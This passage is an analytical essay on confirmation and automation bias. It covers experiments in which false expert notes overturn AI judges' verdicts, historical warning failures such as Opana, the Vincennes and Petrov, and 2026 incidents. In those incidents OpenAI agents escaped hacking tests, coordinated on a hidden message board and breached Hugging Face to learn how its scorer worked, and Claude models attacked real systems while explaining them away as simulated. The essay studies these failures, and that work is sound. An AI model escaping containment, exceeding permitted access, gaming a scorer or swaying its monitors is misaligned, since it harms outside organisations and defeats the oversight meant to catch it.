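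Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect of early mistakes. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start judged later ones about as well as those who saw three right ones. Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people lost faith in a model after seeing it make mistakes. The two findings need not conflict, because Beck and colleagues did not tell participants which suggestions were wrong, and participants who missed the errors had no reason to lose faith.

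Participants missed many errors because they did not understand them. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve results, since extra effort does not help much when people don't know what to look for.

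### AI judges

Companies now use AI models to check the work of other AI models, which produce too much for people to read. The work often comes from an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as moving a database. The AI judge receives a record of those steps and can run code or inspect the result itself. It should be hard to mislead, since it does not depend on anyone else's account of what happened.

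Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this by adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. They told the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident either that the agent had failed to meet some of the requirements or that it had met them all. The added sentence always contradicted the verdict that the same judge had reached without it. They tried this on four models and five sets of tasks, and took the majority of three verdicts each time. Automated tests established whether the agent had really succeeded.

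The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of a database. The judge checked and found all 200 rows in place, but with the note in its instructions, it still marked the task as failed. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

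An expert's opinion is evidence, so a judge should give it some weight. That could justify changing a doubtful verdict, but hardly one that the judge has just confirmed by direct inspection. To see what had gone wrong, Brown and colleagues had three other AI models compare the judge's record with and without the note, and sort each harmful change into one of three kinds:

- In over-trust, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, but then reversed it to match the note.
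- In hallucination, it invented evidence, or a requirement that was not part of the task, to support the note.
- In under-investigation, it searched less than before and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by its larger model, Opus. Of all the mistakes, over-trust is the least like ordinary confirmation bias, because the judge read the evidence correctly. It is closer to Lund's reversal on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. The two other models tested, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, made more of the other mistakes. One of these, under-investigation, resembles what Wason's students did when they announced a rule after trying too few sets of numbers.

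These categories describe the written records better than the causes of the failures, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match how it produced its answer. One of the three models that sorted the failures was also one of the judges tested.

For the two Anthropic models, the note did more damage when the judge had taken more steps to investigate. The correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and difficult cases may have both needed more steps and been easier to overturn. For the other two models, the note did less damage when the judge had taken more steps. More investigation therefore does not reliably prevent the error, but these results do not show that it causes the error.

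In tests on Sonnet 4.6, a note stating that the work contained a certain fault had far more effect than a note asking the judge to check for that fault. The statement had more effect when it was attributed to an expert rather than an earlier AI judge, and when it said "definitely" rather than "might". On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make the judges condemn good work than approve bad work. People in the lie-detection experiment, by contrast, were reluctant to accept an accusation.

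Brown and colleagues also tried four safeguards on Sonnet 4.6. The first column of figures shows how often a false note overturned a correct verdict, and the second shows how often a true note corrected a wrong one.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| A rule that the judge must cite evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
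| Guidance drawn from the judge's earlier work | 8% | 13% |
| A second check of any verdict of failure | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning did the most to protect correct verdicts, but it also made the judge less likely to accept a correction. Whether it is worth using depends on how often the judge is right. If a judge that is right 80% of the time always received a note contradicting its verdict, its accuracy would fall to about 72% without the warning and 78% with it. For a judge that is right only half the time, such notes would raise accuracy to 56% without the warning and about 54% with it. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading hints.

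Asking an AI judge for a particular check seems safer than showing it an earlier reviewer's conclusion. That conclusion can still be useful after the judge has recorded its own verdict.

### When evaluators defer and when they dismiss

Researchers have long known that both tendencies exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which one is likely to dominate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with the interface and with whether people have to account for their decisions.

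Deference seems strongest when people know little about the subject and checking is hard work. The people who discussed questions with an AI had started out barely better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to weigh against its answer. Dismissal is more likely when people think they are good at the task, or when accepting the machine's answer means saying something risky, such as that a person has lied. A staff with a confident estimate and a plan that depends on it is closer to this second group, so it may well treat a program's unwelcome warning much as it would treat a lieutenant's.

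It also matters whether people wanted the machine's output. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who chose to see a lie-detection program's results followed its verdicts that someone was lying more often than people who saw the results automatically. Those who chose to see them may have trusted the program more to begin with, but the finding suggests that a staff will listen more to a warning system it asked for than to one imposed from above.

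A program that gives no alarm may be more dangerous than one that gives an unwelcome alarm. If the staff expects no attack and the program gives no alarm, automation bias and confirmation bias both lead the staff to stop looking. If the program does raise an alarm, automation bias favours believing it while confirmation bias favours dismissing it, so the staff has at least some reason to look again. Agreement between the program and the staff may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that draws on the same reports as the staff, or has learned from the staff's past estimates, will often agree for that reason alone.

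If an evaluator writes down an opinion before seeing the machine's output, others can tell whether the output changed it, but the evaluator then has an opinion to defend. The experiments on diagnosis and online research differ in too many ways to show whether evaluators make fewer mistakes when they form an opinion before or after seeing the output. One possible compromise is to have one analyst work without the program, another work with it, and a third person compare their results.

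### How far lay participants stand in for a staff

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers the closest comparison with a military audience. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tested in 2025, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were also at most 25 years old and had attended university. Each participant had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

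Cadets changed their answer in 14% of the trials with advice, and civilians in 23%. Both groups responded similarly to the AI and the human. But cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had extensive testing and training as when told it was still in testing, while civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and that their trust in AI is better calibrated.

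The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the difference in switching may reflect skill rather than resistance to bias. The civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of the easier trials, where they could have checked the aircraft's features themselves. Judging by the number of trials, this appears to be a percentage of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. If so, the civilians followed about 18% of its wrong advice.

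The cadets had also seen three more years of news about AI than the civilians, and they all came from one academy. They had more military training than the civilians but were not yet officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training and skill change how people use advice. It is weaker evidence of how an intelligence chief uses advice after he has told his commander that the enemy will not attack.

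Even specialists sometimes abandon a correct judgement when an AI disagrees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells, with help from an AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, a difference that could be due to chance. The 38 new mistakes amount to about 7% of all assessments. That figure probably understates how often the experts yielded to bad advice, because the 560 assessments include some in which the AI did not contradict them. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

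Experts can also use a machine to confirm what they already think. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. In another study the paper describes, a pathologist's wrong estimate became more entrenched when the AI made a similar mistake.

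Experiments on lay people are therefore probably a fair guide to the kinds of mistake a staff will make with a machine, but a poor one to how often it will make each. Analysts know more than most of these participants, so they should defer less to a machine on subjects they understand, but they also have more to defend. A researcher could measure the effect of this by showing working analysts a report that contradicts an estimate they have already signed, and telling half of them it came from a program and the rest that it came from a colleague.

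## Incident reports: machine warnings that people explained away

Accidents and false alarms involve people on duty who had to decide quickly what a reading meant, which most of the experiments did not. But they are weaker evidence in that nobody controlled what these people already knew, and writers mostly remember the cases that ended dramatically. Four older cases are still useful because their outcomes differ so much: a surprise attack, the destruction of an airliner, a false alarm that an officer rightly rejected, and a delayed scientific discovery.

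### The radar contact at Opana

Shortly after 7 a.m. on 7 December 1941, Army privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott saw an unusually large echo about 130 miles out on their mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu. They should have shut the set down at seven, but their truck to breakfast was late and Elliott wanted to practise. They telephoned the Army's information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot, was on only his second turn of duty. Tyler told them not to worry about it.

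Tyler expected a flight of American B-17 bombers from California. On his way to work he had heard Hawaiian music on the radio, and a friend had told him that the station played all night when bombers were coming in, to help them navigate. A dozen B-17s were in fact approaching from nearly the same direction, but the radar echo came from the first wave of more than 180 Japanese aircraft, which began bombing within the hour.

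This was assimilation, and it started from a sensible belief. Suppose Tyler initially thought American bombers were a thousand times more likely than an attack. Lockard told him that the echo was the biggest he had seen, but didn't tell him that it might mean more than 50 aircraft. If an attacking force was 20 times more likely than the bombers to produce such a large echo, the odds against an attack fell to 50 to 1, or about a 2% chance of one. Tyler would still have been right to expect bombers, but that chance was more than enough to justify telephoning his superior.

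The Army had also given Tyler almost no instruction, and nobody on duty could tell him which friendly aircraft were in the air. At 6:53 the destroyer *Ward* had reported attacking a submarine off the harbour entrance, but that message went to the Navy, and Tyler did not know about it. The two reports together would have been much more alarming than either alone.

### The *Vincennes* and the climbing airliner

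On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radars and weapons, had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Yet members of the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

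Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. He found that an operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner. After that, some of the crew seem to have unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The report's term for this was "scenario fulfillment".

In this case the contrary evidence was reassuring, and the crew's bias made them too ready to see a threat. They had good reason to worry, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, whose crew had not fired back. Given the danger of waiting, a captain in that position may reasonably shoot at a fairly low probability of attack, but that danger is not evidence about whether an aircraft is climbing.

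Some of the error may have come from the equipment. The displays showed the aircraft's altitude as a number but not whether it was rising, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. Some later analysts also think the system gave the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. If so, anyone who entered the old number would have seen the descending aircraft's altitude instead. The frigate *Sides* was also tracking the airliner, and its commander, David Carlson, later said he had seen it climbing and judged it no threat. It was therefore possible to read the radar data correctly, although Carlson was not fighting gunboats at the time.

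The crew relied on what their colleagues were saying aloud rather than on the recorded altitude. Automation bias would have saved the airliner, because the crew would have deferred to that altitude.

### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

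Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles and could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although missiles launched so recently would still have been below their horizon.

The small number of missiles was a good reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose that on any one night the chance of an American attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, the odds after an alarm would be 100 to 1 against a real attack. If one in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds would rise to 2,500 to 1.

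Tyler and Petrov both used an existing belief to explain away what a machine had detected. Petrov pointed to a detail that fitted a malfunction better than an attack, whereas Tyler did not follow up the size of the echo, which fitted an attack better than a flight of bombers. A reviewer could have noticed this difference without knowing either outcome.

Petrov's argument still rested on a guess about American plans. An attacker who knew what Soviet officers expected might have fired a few missiles first to kill their leaders. He also told his story years later, when everyone knew there had been no attack. In some interviews he put the chance that the alarm was real at about 50%, which suggests he was much less sure than he is in the legend.

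### The ozone readings that nobody deleted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over their Antarctic station had become much thinner each spring. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, but NASA had not announced any thinning. A popular explanation is that NASA's software had deleted the low readings because its programmers thought them impossible.

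The satellite's software kept the low ozone readings but marked values below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of overhead ozone, as doubtful. According to Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, their team noticed in 1984 that the marked readings for October 1983 were clustered over Antarctica. The team compared the satellite's figures with those from an American ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. The station's figures later proved wrong, but at the time they gave it good reason to suspect the satellite. By the time the British paper appeared, Bhartia had submitted a summary of the low readings to a conference to be held that summer.

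The limit of 180 units did reflect an expectation, since scientists had never seen values that low. But the team investigated the readings below it and checked them against a separate instrument, which is the opposite of biased search. Unluckily, that instrument was wrong. Data processing was also slow, so the team was studying the readings months after the satellite took them.

By several accounts, Farman hesitated to publish partly because NASA had reported nothing unusual. His team and NASA's could therefore each have taken the other's silence as a sign that ozone was normal, even though both were checking the same anomaly.

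### What OpenAI's staff saw before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, gives dates for several occasions when its staff had noticed something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
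|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow | The report does not say |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 to 6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of a shared service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it with fixes |
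| 7 July | No new finding reported | Hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led to a hacking test | Responders stopped the tests that day |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

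Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different faults. On 27 June, responders saw the alert, believed it and correctly traced it to the test, and the on-call staff then decided that the test could continue.

OpenAI does not explain that decision. One plausible reason is that people running a hacking test expect to see signs of hacking. If an alert is nearly as likely when agents are attacking their assigned targets as when they are attacking something else, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it does little to distinguish the two cases. Israeli analysts had the same difficulty with the Egyptian exercise of 1973. But a hacking test does not explain why agents were using a software service to leave each other messages, so that detail deserved more weight than the rest of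 the alert.

What happened to this detail is the best evidence in the report that information did not reach the people who needed it. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, during the repairs of 5 and 6 July its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The repairs therefore dealt with weaknesses in the software, and the tests resumed. Agents were online again on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. The leaders may have judged reasonably from what they knew, as may the Israeli officers who studied Jericho Wall in 2022 without its earlier versions.

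OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July shows that, at least officially, it then saw itself as a possible victim of the break-in. That was natural, because customers of a hacked company usually are. Twelve days earlier, however, its own staff had found a serious compromise during a hacking test. Anyone who knew of both events had some reason to ask whether they were connected. Luck played a part in the discovery, because the alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems and did not come from the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

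OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Hindsight may also make the decision of 27 June look worse than it was. OpenAI has not said how often its tools raised similar alerts during hacking tests. If they did so every day and nothing came of it, the on-call staff had some reason, though not a sufficient one, to treat another alert as routine. That would resemble the normalisation of deviance at NASA, but the report does not show that the same people saw the earlier signs.

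OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it was on those who wanted to stop. The rule will cause more false alarms, and staff may come to resent them, but pausing a test for a few hours usually does little harm.

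### Employees' warnings and release dates

People also gave warnings. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported in late September 2026 that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the newspaper, which saw messages, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

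The executives read the emails and answered them, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. If the newspaper's account is complete, they did not dispute that monitoring was weak. They gave a reason for going ahead anyway, much as Montgomery's planners did with the escape of the German 15th Army. An executive who thinks a risk is real but small, and a delay expensive, may make a serious mistake without misreading any evidence. The newspaper may also have left out arguments in the emails, or doubts about them in the executives' replies.

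Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. The employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Readers cannot check the account against the full messages, but neither the anonymity nor the lawsuit makes it false.

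The New York Times also describes how OpenAI treated warnings from outside. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, said his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in the company's official reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and the head of security, who were all responsive. Nobody in this account seems to have disbelieved him. Researchers at another firm, Hacktron, were met with irritation when they showed how they had found a way into OpenAI's systems, but the head of security later apologised and OpenAI paid them for the finding.

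In November, The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Five people described the warnings to the newspaper, and some employees had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. The complaints were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's technology, not about agents under test. They make it more plausible that executives knowingly put speed first, but they do not show that anyone had predicted the events of July. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

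### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company gave them six days in its offices and let them examine only one week of the agents' activity. Ajeya Cotra of METR said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" during those six days, and that they did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. OpenAI said the collaboration had set an important precedent and that it would improve its support for later investigations.

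The reviewers covered 7 to 13 July, which excludes the late May sighting, the decision of 27 June and the discovery on 20 July. Their report therefore mostly describes what the agents did and explains little about why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI's report shows that a team noticed part of the hacking in May, so the same article overstates the case when it says that the agents hacked for two months "without anyone realizing" what they were doing.

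The review shows that a first explanation can be incomplete. Press reports had commonly described the attack on Hugging Face as a search for the test answers. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI's report, which came out the same day, still described agents looking for solutions online. Each description may be true of different agents or dates, since OpenAI's report covered a longer period.

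The records were so long that the reviewers used AI models to help read them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and called the analysis "very credulous". This resembles the experiments in which a false note from an expert led an AI judge to reverse a correct verdict. An investigator who relies on a program to find suspicious behaviour may instead get the suspect's explanation of it.

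A simpler problem was that nobody was looking, and monitoring could have helped with that. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company admitted in a 29 October post that its monitors for misbehaving models had not been active in these hacking tests. When it replayed the recorded events with its current monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. No outsider has published a check of this result. The company also built the expanded monitoring system after studying the incident, so the replay is a much easier test than an unfamiliar failure would be.

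A real case from September is better evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI adds that OpenAI then paused part of its training while it strengthened containment. In June, a person had also investigated an alert, but the test continued. By September, staff knew what such an alert could mean, so recent experience may explain the faster response as much as the software does.

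The new system also partly corrects for the tendency to look only where one expects trouble. Its first stage flags suspicious activity for closer review and also sends on a random 5% of what it has not flagged. If a new kind of misbehaviour never triggers the first stage but appears in 14 separate records, there is about an even chance that the sample will include at least one of them. If it appears in 45, the chance is 90%. The later stages still have to recognise the misbehaviour in the records they receive.

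### Anthropic's search through old records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to begin a review of its hacking tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

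Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second, although it had already held the evidence for up to three months. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

In four of the runs, a model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. Nobody who could have stopped the tests seems to have read this warning at the time. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that monitoring them during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

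Noise explains much of this. The three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Searching for signs of internet access was far more efficient, but nobody had a reason to do that while they believed there was no access. As with Israel's thinner coverage of Gaza, the belief reduced the chance of finding evidence against it, which can happen even if everyone reads the reports fairly.

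Anthropic responded sensibly to news of the break-out at OpenAI. A break-out at one company made it more likely that something similar had happened at another, and searching for such incidents took few resources compared with what it might reveal. Anthropic has urged other AI companies to do the same. In July it was also discussing an outside review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

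### A model that explained away the real internet

Each of the three incidents involved a different Claude model, whose written reasoning shows how it handled signs that its target was real. All three models had instructions stating that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Such tests often include realistic details, so the models had good reason to believe this at first.

Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest case of assimilation. Early in its run, it considered an action that would harm strangers if the internet connection was real, and wrote in its reasoning that the action would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued that the connection was simulated, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) and the date on the computers was in 2026. It went ahead, and the action affected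 15 real systems. When automatic scanners on the real internet reacted, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Neither reason was sound. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so it is likely to encounter later dates and some unfamiliar names on the real internet. Such signs are about as likely in reality as in a simulation. Mythos 5 treated them as proof of a simulation and, according to Anthropic, never returned to the question.

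It could also have stopped while still believing it was probably in a simulation, since harming strangers is far worse than failing a test. Its instructions were strong evidence for a simulation, but after the contrary signs appeared, the alternative was still too likely to ignore.

Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, reached the correct conclusion in all four runs but continued its attack. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The CIA's analysts had treated the Chinese soldiers in Korea in much the same way. The third model, an unreleased research model, also treated real systems as simulated at first. Later it found that one system was unrelated to its task, concluded that it was real and stopped.

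Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The tasks and the evidence each model encountered were different. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though the false instructions do support it. Anthropic still criticises how far Mythos 5 went, whatever the model believed.

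Unlike most of the human evidence, the reasoning in these records cannot have been influenced by hindsight, because the models produced it during the events, before anyone knew the outcome. But Mythos 5 may have produced its argument about the date after something else had already determined what it would do.

### Sorting the cases

The table separates four faults: not looking for a warning, misreading it, not passing it on, and accepting the risk. The last column is a judgement about how well confirmation bias explains each case.

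| Case | Main fault | Fit with confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Opana, 1941 | Misreading | Good, though the expectation was reasonable |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Misreading | Strong for some of the crew |
| Petrov, 1983 | None | He relied on an expectation, with good reason |
| Ozone, 1983 to 1985 | Misreading, because of a faulty check | Weak |
| OpenAI, late May | Probably not passing on | Unknown |
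| OpenAI, 27 June | Misreading or accepting the risk | Possible |
| OpenAI, 5 to 7 July | Not passing on | Weak for the leaders |
| OpenAI, 8 to 19 July | Not looking | Possible |
| OpenAI executives' reply to employees | Accepting the risk | Weak |
| Anthropic's staff, April to July | Not looking | Possible, through a belief that tests were sealed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accepting the risk in two runs, misreading in two | Good for the two misreadings |
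| Claude Mythos 5 | Misreading | Strong |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to classify. The on-call staff may have misread the alert and thought the agents were only doing their assigned task, or they may have understood that the agents had gone further and accepted the risk because they thought this did not matter. They may also have believed they lacked the authority to stop a test that another team was running. OpenAI's plan to clarify who may pause or end such activity suggests that this authority was unclear, but the report does not connect the plan with the decision.

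Company reports are poor evidence about such questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. Anthropic's account describes in some detail what its models wrote, but includes little about what its staff assumed between April and July. Because lawyers, customers and investors also read these reports, both companies have reason to describe a fault in a system more fully than a person's mistake. Anthropic also says it follows a "blameless" approach to such reviews, which may encourage staff to speak openly inside the company but leaves outsiders with little of what they said.

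The Agranat and *Challenger* commissions could call witnesses and compare their testimony with documents written before the event. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the 2026 incidents. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Sabin, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, so some of the staff's messages may still become public. Until then, confirmation bias is easier to demonstrate in Mythos 5's reasoning than in that of the people who were supposed to monitor the tests.
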